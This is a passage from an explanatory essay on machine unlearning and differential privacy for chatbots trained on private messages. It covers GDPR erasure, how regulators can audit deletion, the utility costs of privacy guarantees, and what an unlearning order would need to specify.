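A regulator that can only chat with the finished product can try to extract the deleted message, but it cannot measure how the company's update changed the model. If it has both the old and new versions, it can compare the probability each assigns to the message. Access to the weights reveals more, including the direction in which the update moved them.

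The same comparison can harm the people who asked for deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared a model's answers before and after a record was deleted to work out whether the record had been in the training data. For one simple classifier, an ordinary membership test did no better than guessing, but comparing the two versions raised the score to 0.89. Deletion can expose people in this way even if the company retrains the model properly. If a depression app publishes its model's weights, someone who kept the old version could compare it with the new one and discover that Anna had been in the data. An auditor should therefore receive both versions in confidence.

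The results will still be probabilities. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding et al., 2026) models an audit in which the regulator runs several independent tests and finds a breach if any of them fails. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of exposing a company that ignored a deletion request. Ten tests would expose it 89% of the time. But if each test also has a 1% chance of failing a compliant company, about one in ten compliant companies would fail the audit.

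Companies have a reason to unlearn as little as possible, because more thorough unlearning usually makes the model worse. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on this loss grows with the square of the share of data deleted, so removing twice as much could quadruple the loss. Lin and colleagues also find that regulators get better results for their money by announcing how intensively they will inspect than by keeping it secret, since companies then adjust their conduct in advance. The incentive to do little is real, but the mathematics assumes models much simpler than chatbots, so the exact figures should not guide policy.

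### Does unlearning give the law what it asks for?

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. It does not explain how to erase data from a trained model, and lawyers still disagree about when the right applies to the model itself. Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning does not fill this gap, for reasons beyond the quality of today's methods.

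They start by distinguishing removal from suppression. If a law requires a company to remove training data, making the model less likely to output that data is not compliance. But if the law governs what users see, removal may not be enough. A model can produce a phone number it never trained on, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Even if all of Anna's messages were deleted, it might still infer her illness from similar patients' data and details that a user types in.

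They conclude that regulators should decide which goal they want to achieve and then ask whether the company made reasonable best efforts, without expecting perfect results. They see some precedent for suppression in a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, under which Google had to hide certain search results in EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information.

The comparison with Google is limited because a search engine links to pages that somebody else has published, and hiding the link removes most of the harm. A company that trained on Anna's private messages took the information itself, and hiding it from users does not undo that.

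*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection about inference. It reserves "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, such as the ability to help make weapons. It calls removing the effect of particular records "untraining", and classes privacy requests as untraining. Anna's request should therefore be judged against a model trained on everything except her data. If that model would also guess that her biopsy is on a Thursday, the company has not failed.

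An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in that set and the probability that retraining without the deleted data does so differ by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. When ε and δ are both 0, the results of the two procedures are indistinguishable.

If the model barely learned anything from Anna's message, retraining without it would give nearly the same model. Under this definition, however, the company could then properly respond to her request by leaving the weights alone. To Anna, this would look the same as being ignored, which is one reason the company should have to produce evidence.

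In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) go further and argue that the law never required companies to remove all influence of the deleted data. Anonymous information is outside the GDPR, so in their view a company can satisfy a deletion request by ensuring that whatever remains is anonymous. They propose training a first model on privacy-protected data, then fine-tuning it on the original data. When someone asks for deletion, the company returns to the first model and fine-tunes it again without that person's records.

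This reading fits the EDPB's anonymity test. It is convincing when someone gave valid consent and later withdrew it, but less so when the company took the data unlawfully, because a regulator may then also want to remove the commercial gain. The method has so far worked on tables and images. Chats would be harder to protect in advance because the identifying details are spread through free text.

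### Limiting what a model can learn from one person

Differential privacy is meant to prevent the problem during training. The usual method limits how far any one example can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise to the adjustment. The trained model should be almost the same whether or not a particular example was in the data.

Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit of data. Training is differentially private if, for every set R of possible models,

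Pr(training on D gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in R) + δ

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value protects people better. The table illustrates this with an observer who initially considers it 50% likely that Anna's data were used. It gives the highest confidence the observer could reach by studying the model, ignoring δ, which should be tiny.

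| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities (e^ε) | Observer's highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are worst-case limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Even so, a company that advertises differential privacy without stating ε has promised very little.

A differential privacy guarantee must also state what counts as one unit. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy, with ε of no more than 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At a dozen tokens per message, an average Iruda user's 15,700 messages would fill about 184 such sequences. Under the standard rule that Triantafillou and colleagues cite, ε grows in proportion to the number of records, so the bound for all of that user's messages would be ε = 368, which is too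 large to be a meaningful guarantee.

User-level differential privacy solves this by letting D and D′ differ in everything one user contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways to achieve it. A company can give each record stronger protection and cap the number of records per user, or it can directly limit the combined effect of each user's records on the weights. A cap of ten messages per user would have left Scatter Lab with 6 million of its 9.4 billion messages.

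The definition still has to specify who counts as the user. *It's My Data Too* (2025) notes that a single email may contain private information about several people. If the company attributes an email only to its sender, the guarantee for Anna does not cover what Ben writes to her. The paper proposes attributing each training example to everyone associated with it. This protects more people, but makes the training data harder to select because their messages overlap. The guarantee for Anna would still not cover Ben's email to his uncle about her biopsy unless the company recognised that the email also concerned her.

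### The price of the guarantee

VaultGemma's developers found no memorisation when they tested about a million training samples, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had some. But VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8 for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B. The developers describe VaultGemma as about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy does not account for the entire gap.

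Fine-tuning gives a cleaner comparison, because researchers can train the same model with and without the guarantee. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports these results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ε = 8 | 77.1% | 48.3% |
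| ε = 5 | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| ε = 3 | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Most of the loss comes from adopting differential privacy at all. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 3 makes the guarantee far stronger and lowers the score on each task by only about two more points. A company that has accepted the initial loss therefore has little reason to choose a weak setting.

Researchers disagree about whether this protection can replace deletion. Triantafillou and colleagues note that a differentially private model already meets the formal definition of untraining for a single record, so the company need not change it. *Machine Unlearning* objects that the record may still have a small influence, and that only ε = 0 would rule this out, but then the model could learn nothing. A small ε covering everything about Anna would probably be enough to protect her privacy, but it would not give the company a legal basis for using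 her messages.

### What an unlearning order would have to specify

Before accepting unlearning, a regulator should ask whether the company still has a version of the model from before it used the conversations. If it does, as the start-up behind Confidant would, an order to retrain from that version would be easier to check and more reliable than any approximate method. Unlearning is worth considering mainly when the conversations went into pretraining and no version without them exists.

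The order would then have to define the data, because "Anna's personal data" is too vague for an engineer to act on. The regulator could require the company to search every user's files, including quoted emails and duplicate uploads, for her name, number and known aliases, and to treat messages about her illness as her data even if Ben wrote them. The order should also list the places to search, such as logs, backups, training sets and stored summaries, and cover later models that the company built from the same weights.

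It should also state the result the company has to achieve. A useful standard is a model that behaves like one trained without the data, with pass marks fixed before anyone sees the results. The tests would cover:

- extraction of the deleted messages and of the facts in them, including reworded versions;
- membership scores, with a comparison that the auditor has validated on a retrained model, if necessary a smaller one;
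- performance on ordinary tasks, so that the company cannot pass by breaking the model;
- the same measurements after a round of fine-tuning on new, harmless chats, and again after each major update.

The auditor needs the old weights, the new weights and a record of the training data. The old weights and that record contain what the company is supposed to erase, so the order could place them under seal with the auditor, bar the company from using them, and set a date for their destruction. The company should filter the chatbot's output until the work is finished.

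Finally, the order needs a deadline for passing the tests. A company that misses it should have to withdraw the model or retrain it without the data. Otherwise, the company could try an inexpensive method, report that it had not worked, and keep the model.
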